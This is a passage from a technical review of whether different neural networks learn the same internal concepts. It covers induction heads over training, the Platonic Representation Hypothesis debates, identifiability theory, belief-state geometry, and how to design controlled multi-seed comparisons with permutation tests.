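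By contrast, removing induction heads affected Olsson and colleagues' measure more than removing function vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two studies therefore disagree partly because they use the same term for different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt also see a problem for strong versions of universality, since the same kind of head can matter a great deal in one model and very little in another.

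The two kinds of head developed in a more consistent order. In all seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers never saw a head change in the other direction.

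Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. Another possibility is that function vector heads still perform induction but also do other things, which lowers their induction scores. They think the first explanation fits better, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores also hurt the model's performance a lot. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

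The ability to learn from context can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label an image after seeing eight other labelled images. Each kind of image always had the same label during training, so a model could either memorise the labels or copy them from matching images in the sequence. The researchers checked which it was doing by testing it on sequences that gave familiar images new labels.

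Singh and colleagues found that their models first learned to copy, then gradually lost this ability and relied on memorised labels instead, while their training error kept falling. They ran most of the models for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, too soon to see the decline. Deeper models weren't consistently better at keeping the ability, but a penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it.

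These were small models trained on artificial tasks, with two seeds per setting, so language models may not lose the ability in this way. But the result shows the risk of comparing models at a single checkpoint. Two models could develop in the same order and still appear to use different methods because one is further along in training.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott studied previous-token heads, which carry out the first step of the induction circuit, and showed in more detail how much the timing varies with seed and model size. The study used nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, with 16 checkpoints per model, most from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

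At each checkpoint, the models processed sentences from ten English stories. For each head and sentence, Trott calculated

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that goes from token i to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token has an R of 1. He then recorded the highest value that any head in the model reached.

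The rise around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, was so similar across the 36 models that a single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 otherwise. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear.

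Differences between model sizes were smaller. In larger models, attention to the previous token started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. Two larger models also tended to have more similar curves than two smaller ones. Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no effect on when induction heads form, but the two findings are compatible, because a previous-token head could form slightly earlier without the whole circuit doing so.

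The heads tended to be in the middle layers, but their exact positions varied even more between model sizes than between seeds of the same size.

Trott measured the heads' attention, not their function. His checkpoints also can't establish whether previous-token heads form before induction heads, because Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in Pythia at about the same step. The standard induction circuit needs a previous-token head, so some of the order may be unavoidable. Finding that models develop two unrelated circuits in the same order would be more informative.

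### Stable circuits with changing parts

Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of different Pythia models. According to Trott, the circuits developed similarly in models of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues add that the overall mechanisms stayed consistent while the components implementing them changed considerably. A catalogue that lists a circuit by its neurons or heads could therefore be out of date at the next checkpoint, even if its description of the mechanism still holds.

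*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured this turnover in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Xu looked for induction heads at ten checkpoints for each model. About two-thirds of the final heads already qualified within the first 2% of training, but so did many heads that later stopped qualifying. Of all the heads in either the early or the final group, only about a third were in both (a Jaccard similarity of about one-third).

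Some of the heads that stopped qualifying as induction heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Removing these no longer affected the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token. Removing those still impaired this ability, so they remained part of the circuit even though their attention no longer looked like induction. A study that tracks only attention, like Trott's, would not reveal this difference.

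Xu also reports that induction heads form long before attention sinks in the two OLMo models, but this compares the formation of a few induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. In OLMo 1B, induction heads appeared at 23 billion tokens, while sinks made up half of all heads only by 264 billion. The figures for OLMoE were 20 billion and 419 billion. Xu dates the first sink in OLMo 1B to 10 billion tokens, before the induction heads. In OLMoE, both were already present at the earliest available checkpoint, so their order is unknown.

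Xu also dates OLMo's induction heads much later than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported. Aoyama and colleagues thought that OLMo models had probably passed this stage before their first public checkpoint. Xu counts a head only if its attention to the right token is at least 50 times the baseline, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers can compare dates across models only if they use the same threshold for each one.

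### From single words to longer patterns

The order in which models learn the statistics of text seems more general. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues, who compared models' predictions with simple counts from text. The predictions followed the frequencies of single words very early in training, then those of word pairs, then those of groups of three, and so on. After "sat on the", for example, a model would first favour words that are common everywhere, then words that often follow "the", then words that often follow "on the". The same order appeared in models of different sizes and architectures.

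Models may go through similar stages as they learn to use the text they are given. Edelman and colleagues, cited by Aoyama and colleagues, trained small models on sequences of symbols, with new probabilities for each sequence. The models first treated every symbol as equally likely, then used the frequency of each symbol in the current sequence, and finally used the frequency of pairs of symbols. This last stage required induction heads.

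Biderman and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Saphra and Lopez in which representations of syntax (grammar) developed before those of semantics (meaning). They cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that a smooth fall in average error can hide sudden improvements in particular skills. Comparing two models' average error could therefore miss differences in the order in which they learned those skills.

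Michaelov and colleagues compared the models' predictions, so their result doesn't show that the models share features. Chang and Bergen provide some evidence from inside the models. They found that early in training, a small part of the network predicts each word from the one before it. But most research on the order of learning is about attention heads or word statistics rather than concepts such as French text or dog faces.

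Researchers can follow such concepts by training a crosscoder on several checkpoints of the same model instead of on two different models. Each feature then has a separate decoder vector for every checkpoint. If a feature's vector has length 0.0 at step 1,000, 0.9 at step 10,000 and 1.1 at step 100,000, the feature probably formed between the first two checkpoints. Doing the same for a second model and matching the features would show whether both models learned them in the same order.

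Crosscoders' bias towards shared entries could make a feature appear to exist at a checkpoint before it formed. Activations can also grow during training, which would lengthen the decoder vectors unless researchers put the activations from all checkpoints on a common scale.

### Interventions on training

Two changes that always happen in the same order may still have a common cause. Researchers can test for this by changing when the first one happens and checking whether the timing of the second shifts too, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads by modifying the attention keys.

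*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) examines how masked language models learn grammar. The models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and their grammatical abilities improved sharply afterwards. Chen and colleagues then changed when this representation developed. Biderman and colleagues report that this confirmed the representation caused the later improvement. The result is stronger evidence than timing alone, but intervening on training can have side effects, so researchers need to check that the intervention didn't affect grammar in some other way.

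Intervening on a component at several checkpoints can also show when it matters, including effects early in training that a test of the finished model would miss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied two-layer transformers that learned to copy labels from examples. In the finished model, the induction heads were in the second layer, and cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Early in training, however, the first-layer heads reduced the model's error through that connection.

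Class-selective neurons may be an example of a feature that remains in a network after it stops being useful. These neurons are active mainly for one of a classifier's output classes, such as buses. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leavitt and Morcos that found these neurons harm performance, although they had seemed a promising way to understand a network. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues traced the neurons to early training and concluded that they were left over from it. Li and colleagues suspected that the cruder rule in some of their bracket models was also left over from early training.

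This complicates the search for universal features. Two networks could both have a neuron for buses because they went through the same early stage, even though neither relies on its bus neuron by the end of training. Researchers could correctly identify the neuron as shared from its high matching score, but they would be wrong to list it among the features important to the finished networks.

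## Why would different networks arrive at the same concepts?

Two networks can share a feature simply because both went through the same stage early in training. Several theories offer more general reasons for agreement, and they differ on how much the architecture and training objective should matter.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become more capable, those with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and text.

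Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations can solve a thousand tasks than can solve ten, so training on more tasks and more data leaves fewer solutions. A larger model is also more likely to express the best solution, if there is one. Finally, networks tend to find simple fits even when they could fit the same data in many complicated ways, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with model size.

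If Huh and colleagues are right, architecture should matter less as models grow. Their prediction about objectives is weaker, because different objectives should lead to the same representation only if similar solutions satisfy them. They accept that a system that only predicts protein structures may share little with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity f(a)·f(b) that it gives to two observations equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

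PMI(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b is log(P(a | b) / P(a)), where P(a) is how often a occurs in general and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If grass appears in 10% of all scenes but in 60% of scenes near a cow, the PMI of grass and cow is log 6, or about 1.8. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, the word "grass" would occur near "cow" exactly as often as pictures of grass occur near pictures of cows, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

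Real pictures and texts don't correspond one to one. For example, Huh and colleagues point out that it's hard to convey a belief in free speech in a picture. But they also found a real case that resembles the ideal one. If colours are arranged by how often they occur together in photographs, the result is roughly the same as the arrangement of colour words in language models, and it also matches how people perceive colours.

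Most of their evidence comes from neighbour overlap, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. The models differed in architecture, objective and data, so it's unclear from this result which of these differences no longer affected agreement among the stronger models.

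To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues gave the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours. With 1,024 images, they would share 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. They also mention that convergence could come from AI researchers rather than from the world the models represent, since researchers have similar preferences and hardware and so tend to build similar models.

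### Disputes over the measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) objects that some similarity scores rise with model size even if two models have nothing in common. For unrelated activations, CKA rises as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the highest score across all pairs of layers from the two models, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

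To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then calculated the highest score again. They repeated this many times and took the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed as a threshold τ. The calibrated version of a score s is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

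The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. It is based on recalculated similarity scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA, which compares overall geometry, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, but calibration reduced this to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

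*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison confuses two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two models had in common rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

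Next, You and colleagues required the shared links to have similar lengths in both models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some drop was inevitable, since any mismatch lowers the score. More importantly, the trend with model size also flattened as the requirement tightened. They concluded that models agree on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but agree much less on how far apart those inputs are.

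*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes both interpretations. The spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. So You and colleagues' global measure is largely a local one. The calibration can also create the result that Gröger and colleagues reported. The threshold for CKA depends mainly on the layers whose activations vary in the most directions, so it can rise faster with model size than the score does. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi, Han and colleagues instead compared fixed layers from the middle or end of the networks, the trend kept its sign. Whether global geometry converges is therefore still unresolved.

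### Disputes over scale and modality

In a collection of only 1,024 images, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model might both match it to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model might match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption that names the same make.

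They tested this by increasing the collection to 15 million images. With ten neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the number of neighbours instead grew with the collection, to 1% of its size, the overlap stayed about the same.

Shi, Han and colleagues point out that keeping the number of neighbours at ten while the collection grows means comparing the models at shorter distances, which could explain at least part of the fall. That doesn't make the fall an artefact, because pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Networks can therefore agree about fine distinctions when they receive the same kind of input, but vision and language models seem to agree mainly on broad categories.

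Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions were lowering the agreement, by having a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. With these captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest differences between inputs. It was only 51 to 58% when measured by a method that ranks all the distances.

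The tendency for more capable models to agree more has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Those that beat the original study's strongest model on reasoning and knowledge tests didn't agree more with DINOv2, although the earlier trend predicted they would. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common sense. Koepke and colleagues didn't improve the vision and language models together, so a better vision model might still raise agreement.

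None of these measures identifies individual concepts, since they compare only how models arrange inputs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a connection between the two. They describe a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes X has, such as "furry" or "four-legged". M measures how strongly a particular model represents each attribute, A contains the model's directions for those attributes, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Architecture and training objective can change M and A, but Z is the same for every model.

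This would explain why models agree more on neighbours than on distances. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so they are close together in any good model, but their exact distance depends on M and A. The noise should shrink with more training data. Consistent with this, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones.

Bangachev and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on many models and found that vision and language models often agreed more in their sparse codes than in their original activations. This is encouraging for universality, but they compared only how the codes arrange inputs. Two dictionaries with different entries could give the same arrangement, so the result doesn't establish that the models share the attributes in Z.

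### Models with the same predictions

Identifiability theory asks how much a model's predictions determine about its representations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves a result for models that calculate probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Most language models have this form. Here x is the text so far, f(x) is the network's final vector for it, and g(y) is a learned vector for each possible next token y. Both vectors have M entries. Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is unrelated to the list of attributes above.

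Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and token. Taking logarithms gives

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x)

The Z terms are the same for every token, so subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes them:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

The proof now needs the outputs to be varied enough. There must be M other tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let these differences be the columns of a matrix L, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. The M equations then become

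Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

Because the columns of L are independent, Lᵀ has an inverse, and

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The same matrix A works for every text, so the two representations differ only by a linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) includes a version of the proof that also shows A is invertible. That version relies on the vectors f(x) varying in all M dimensions, which would be impossible if A reduced the number of dimensions.

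This argument doesn't depend on the architecture. If a transformer and a state space model meet the conditions, their final representations must be linearly equivalent, however they computed them. The objective matters because it determines what the models predict. A next-token model and a masked model estimate different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't imply that their representations are equivalent. The condition on outputs also excludes many image classifiers. One with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer has only nine independent differences between outputs, but it would need 512.

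Even if all the conditions hold, a text can have different nearest neighbours in the two models. Doubling the first entry of every f(x) and halving the first entry of every g(y) leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose three texts are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so that the second is nearest to the first. After the doubling, the second is at (4, 0), and the third is nearest to the first.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the same sparse features either. A linear readout that detects French in one model has an equivalent in the other. But the directions a sparse autoencoder learns depend on lengths and angles, which A can change, so it may divide the two spaces differently. Longon and colleagues give conditions under which two models would yield the same features, up to order and sign. Both models must mix the same sparse set of features, the mixing must roughly preserve the length of any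 sparse combination, and the method of separating the features must be exact. These conditions assume that the models share features, so they can't explain why different models would learn the same ones.

The theorem constrains circuits even less, because it covers only the final vector, and two networks could compute that vector in entirely different ways in their earlier layers. The theorem also doesn't apply to the two networks that add modulo 7, because they score the wrong answers differently.

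Separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, doesn't guarantee similar representations. The derivation above suggests why, since it depends on the logarithms of all the probabilities, including tiny ones. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the logarithms differ by 13.8, but this adds only about 0.000014 to the divergence. Such a difference barely affects the training loss, so two models can predict text about equally well even if no linear map closely relates their representations.

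### Beliefs about hidden states

Another account derives the geometry from the process that generates the data. Suppose a machine prints only the letters a and b, and has a hidden switch with two positions. In position A it prints an a 80% of the time, and in position B it prints a b 80% of the time. After each letter, the switch has a 10% chance of changing position. The best way to predict the next letter is to keep track of how likely the switch is to be at A. If both positions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives these values after two letters:

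| Text so far | Probability that the switch is at A | Probability that the next letter is a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bb | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| ab | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ba | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The probabilities in the middle column are called belief states. The theory predicts that a network trained on these letters will represent the four texts along a line, in this order and with this relative spacing. With three hidden positions, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so each text corresponds to a point in a triangle.

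Belief states can contain more than the next prediction. If a machine prints x, x, x, y over and over, the next letter is x after both the first x and the second, but the letter after that is x in the first case and y in the second. A network that represents belief states should represent these two situations differently.

Shai and colleagues tested the theory in 2024 by training small transformers on text from hidden processes they had designed. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern inside the triangle, and a linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced this pattern. For another process, in which different belief states can give the same next-token prediction, the expected geometry was missing from the last layer and appeared only when they combined activations from several layers.

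The theory predicts the same geometry in any architecture that learns to predict the text well. A recurrent network has to store something like a belief state, because it can't go back to earlier tokens. A transformer could calculate each prediction afresh, so finding belief states there is more surprising. In 2025, Riechers and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks on processes that require a more general kind of belief state, and reported that the geometry was largely independent of the architecture. The training objective should matter more, because a masked model also receives the letters after a gap, so its best estimate of the switch's position would be different.

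This is more specific than the Platonic hypothesis, because the researchers can calculate the expected geometry before they train a network. But the calculation requires knowing the hidden process, and nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, or whether they would correspond to concepts a person could name. The tests also allow any linear map, so they leave lengths and angles undetermined, as identifiability does.

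### Reasons for networks to differ

Networks can also reach different solutions that are equally good. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can learn to reproduce its input. It multiplies the input by e to get the neuron's activation, then multiplies the activation by w to get the output. Any weights with ew = 1 reproduce the input exactly, including e = w = 1 and e = 2, w = 0.5.

The starting weights determine which solution the network reaches. If Loss′ is the slope of the error with respect to the product ew, and training takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

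de/dt = −w · Loss′ and dw/dt = −e · Loss′

The resulting changes in e² and w² are equal, so e² − w² stays constant throughout training. With positive weights, a run that starts with e² − w² = 0 ends at e = w = 1, while one that starts with e² − w² = 3.75 ends at e = 2 and w = 0.5.

Shi, Han and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear networks with many neurons. Each run can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the relative distances between inputs. The CKA between two runs with random starting weights is then almost certain to be below 1, and more training data doesn't remove the difference. Weight decay removes it by favouring solutions with small weights. In the one-neuron example, weight decay favours the first solution, where e² + w² is 2, over the second, where the sum is 4.25.

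This conflicts with the idea that enough data and tasks will force networks to agree. Extra data can rule out solutions that predict worse, but it can't separate solutions that predict equally well. Still, the proof assumes a linear network and infinitely small training steps. When Shi, Han and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet the proof's assumptions, the results contradicted several of its predictions.

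They also show how different objectives can lead to different distances even when two networks learn the same relationships. They compared two contrastive objectives in an idealised case with unlimited data. With one objective, the similarity between two inputs follows the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than by chance, as in Huh and colleagues' argument. With the other, it follows the ratio itself. If D is the squared distance between two inputs in the first network, then in the second it is

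2(1 − exp(−D/2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. One was four times the other and is now only 2.2 times as large, but the order of the distances never changes. The two networks therefore have identical nearest neighbours but a CKA below 1. Different objectives could produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported in this way, although real vision and language models differ in much more than a formula for distances.

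A bias towards simple solutions can make networks with different architectures less similar, although Huh and colleagues expect it to make networks more similar, because what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. Mamba's one-layer induction circuit and the transformer's two-layer circuit each suit the components available, so a stronger bias towards simplicity could make the two circuits more different. The effect of weight decay on Li and colleagues' bracket models shows that the optimiser also matters.

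### What a theory of training could add

None of these accounts predicts which concepts a given architecture and objective will produce. A theory that did so would have to explain why training reaches one solution rather than another that also fits the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to emerge and proposes calling it learning mechanics. The paper points out that researchers know every ingredient of training exactly, including the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights, and can measure every weight and activation during training. The difficulty is that these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

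They cite as evidence that researchers can already completely solve some simple cases, such as deep linear networks. They also cite behaviours that recur across many systems, including similar representations in different models, as facts the theory should explain.

A theory of this kind would help researchers interpret comparisons between models. At present, they can judge a pair's matching score only against the scores of other pairs. If a theory predicted 0.70 for two architectures, a measured score of 0.55 would be evidence that some assumption was wrong. The theory could also identify which settings affect the outcome, such as the size of the starting weights or weight decay, so researchers would know which ones to keep the same.

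Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect learning mechanics to describe mainly averages and other coarse statistics. It might therefore predict what share of their features two networks have in common, but researchers would still have to look inside the networks to see whether both have a curve detector.

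## What would a controlled comparison need?

No theory yet predicts which training settings shape a model's concepts, so researchers have to test this by experiment. Ideally they would train models that differ in only one setting. But there are many other settings to hold fixed, and some can't stay the same when the architecture changes.

### The model instance

Trott calls a single trained model a model instance and defines it by its architecture, initial weights and training data, though he notes that the definition could include more. Anyone comparing concepts also has to keep track of the order of the data, the training objective, the tokenizer, the optimiser and its settings (such as learning rate and weight decay), and the amount of compute. In the experiments described above, for example, weight decay influenced which rule the bracket models learned, and batch size affected when induction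 heads formed.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. Most research questions are about the procedure. For example, "Mamba-130M has a feature for French" is a claim about an artifact, while "state space models learn a feature for French" is about a procedure and needs evidence from more than one model.

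Sellam and colleagues also found it hard to repeat a procedure exactly. They retrained BERT-Base, a language model that Google released in 2018, 25 times with different seeds. The original training text wasn't available, so they used a newer collection made in the same way, and they changed a few settings, including the number of training steps. On most tests the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage.

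Even a new seed can change the training sequences themselves, not just their order. As van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias*, the software behind the Pythia models shuffles documents before joining them into sequences.

### Confounds in released models

When studies compare released models, the models usually differ in several of these items at once. According to *Seq vs Seq*, earlier studies that compared encoders such as BERT with decoders such as GPT-2 either had to use models that differed in size, training text and recipe, or used models trained on very little data.

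Adding more released models doesn't necessarily help. Trott points out that these models aren't a representative sample of possible models, because most exist to serve particular research or commercial interests. Models from one developer also tend to share both data and design, so including ten of them instead of one doesn't separate the effects of data from those of design.

Some models with different architectures also derive from the same original model. Linear attention reduces computation by compressing earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. Developers often produce linear-attention models by converting an existing transformer and training the result to imitate the original, a process called distillation. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) proposes a way to set the initial weights for such a conversion and cites several earlier methods, including one from 2021 that turns transformers into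 recurrent networks. A converted model may have kept features from the original, so a match between the two is poor evidence that their architectures lead to the same concepts independently. The same problem arises when comparing two models distilled from one original. A study of universality should either leave out such related models or count each related group as one observation.

### Parameters, compute or loss

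Researchers who train their own models still have to decide what to equalise. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares one-billion-parameter models on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The transformer needs about 18% more compute per text than Mamba, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba also has 2.5 times as many parameters per block as the transformer. Matching the models' parameter counts therefore leaves them with different compute, while matching their compute could let Mamba train on about 18% more text.

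Each choice answers a different question:

| Made equal | Question | What may differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters and training text | Do two designs of the same size learn different concepts from the same text? | Compute and quality of prediction |
| Compute | What does each design learn on a fixed budget? | Model size or amount of text |
| Loss (average prediction error) | Do models that predict equally well represent the same things? | Amount of training |

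Researchers can equalise loss by saving checkpoints of the better model during training and using the one that matches the worse model's final loss. This rules out the possibility that one model simply learned more, a possibility that weakened the comparison between transformers and older recurrent networks. But if the better model predicts well because it learned a concept that the other lacks, the matching checkpoint may come from before it learned that concept, and the researchers would miss the effect they were looking for.

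Losses from different objectives aren't comparable. For example, predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides is easier than predicting it from those on the left alone. Models trained on the same amount of text can also get different numbers of predictions to learn from. For most of their training, the Ettin encoders in *Seq vs Seq* had 30% of their tokens hidden, so they got about 300 predictions from every 1,000 tokens, while the paired decoders got nearly 1,000.

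Matching models by size requires deciding which parameters to count. Pythia-160M appears to have 30 million more parameters than Mamba-130M, but Wang and colleagues explain that Pythia stores a separate vocabulary table for its output, which contains about 30 million parameters.

For a study of concepts, matching models on parameter count and training text is a sensible default. Researchers can then repeat the analysis on checkpoints with equal loss, which requires no further training.

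 Researchers can then repeat the analysis on checkpoints with equal loss, which requires no further training.

Identical settings aren't always fair, because a learning rate that suits one architecture may work badly for another. Arora and colleagues tried learning rates across a thousandfold range for every architecture and compared the best models. This took about 200 training runs per experiment, which was feasible only because the models were tiny.

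The component that matters can also be one that an architecture's name doesn't identify. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared several architectures on artificial tasks, with seeds fixed so that every model saw identical sequences. Adding Canon layers, small components that mix each token with its neighbours, drastically changed the comparison and raised the depth of reasoning the models could manage two- to fourfold. Mamba's short convolution does a similar job, and Arora and colleagues found that much of Mamba's behaviour depends on it. A study comparing attention with state space models should therefore add or remove this component in both.

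### Seeds and controls

A controlled comparison needs more than one run per condition, even if the runs have similar accuracy. Sellam and colleagues tested how their 25 copies of BERT decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was about the same in every copy, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of around one point. But gender bias, measured as the correlation between a copy's choices and the real proportion of women in each occupation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Two researchers with one copy each could have reached opposite conclusions about whether BERT has a serious gender bias.

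Some training runs also fail. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low scores. If one run in five fails like this, a set of five will include at least one failure about two-thirds of the time. Researchers should decide before training what counts as a failed run, or they may be tempted to exclude runs that spoil a result.

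Each comparison should change one more thing than the last, as in Wang and colleagues' study: first the dictionary's seed, then the model's seed, then the architecture. The change of model seed can be split in two, as Van der Wal and colleagues did by training six extra 160M models, three with only a new data order and three with only new initial weights. Each architecture also needs its own untrained control, since an untrained Mamba may preserve different information about its input than an untrained transformer.

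Similarity measures can disagree for good reasons, as they do for the two networks that add modulo 7, so a study should report several. It should also use more than one collection of text. *Position* cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, in which neurons and directions seemed to represent simple concepts partly because the test data covered such a narrow range. Finally, researchers should remove a sample of the matched features from each model and compare the effects on its output, because models with similar accuracy can use different mechanisms, as Arora and colleagues found with Mamba and Based.

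Researchers should write down their predictions, thresholds and choice of layers before they see the results. Nagaraj and colleagues, by contrast, chose their threshold of 0.35 after seeing the scores. *Position* describes a better example, in which researchers predicted that Pythia models would be more likely to memorise text from late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Because they had stated it in advance, nobody could suspect them of inventing it to fit the later data.

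### Why pairs of models aren't independent data

Ten models form 45 pairs, but the scores for those pairs are not independent. Each model appears in nine pairs, so one unusual model affects a fifth of the scores.

Suppose a study has five transformers and five Mambas, and architecture makes no difference. Any two normal models have a similarity of 0.76, but one transformer's training went wrong and it scores 0.60 against every other model. The ten pairs of Mambas average 0.76. The 25 mixed pairs average 0.728, because five of them include the faulty transformer. A t-test on these 35 scores gives a p-value of about 0.02, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a difference between the architectures. The test treats the five low scores as independent evidence, although they all come from one failed run.

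A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels of whole models:

1. Calculate the difference of interest, here 0.76 − 0.728 = 0.032.
2. Leave all 45 similarity scores as they are, but reassign the labels "transformer" and "Mamba" among the ten models, five of each.
3. Recalculate the difference, and repeat for all 252 possible assignments.
4. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the original.

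In half of the assignments, the faulty model is labelled a transformer and the difference is 0.032. In the other half, it is labelled a Mamba and the difference is −0.032. The p-value is therefore 0.5, so the test gives no evidence that architecture has an effect.

This test also sets a minimum number of seeds. Suppose it uses the difference between the average similarity within architectures and the average between them. Swapping the two architecture labels on every model leaves that difference unchanged, so at least two label assignments always give the observed value. With five seeds per architecture, the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three, it is 2/20, or 0.1, so even perfect separation between the architectures couldn't reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

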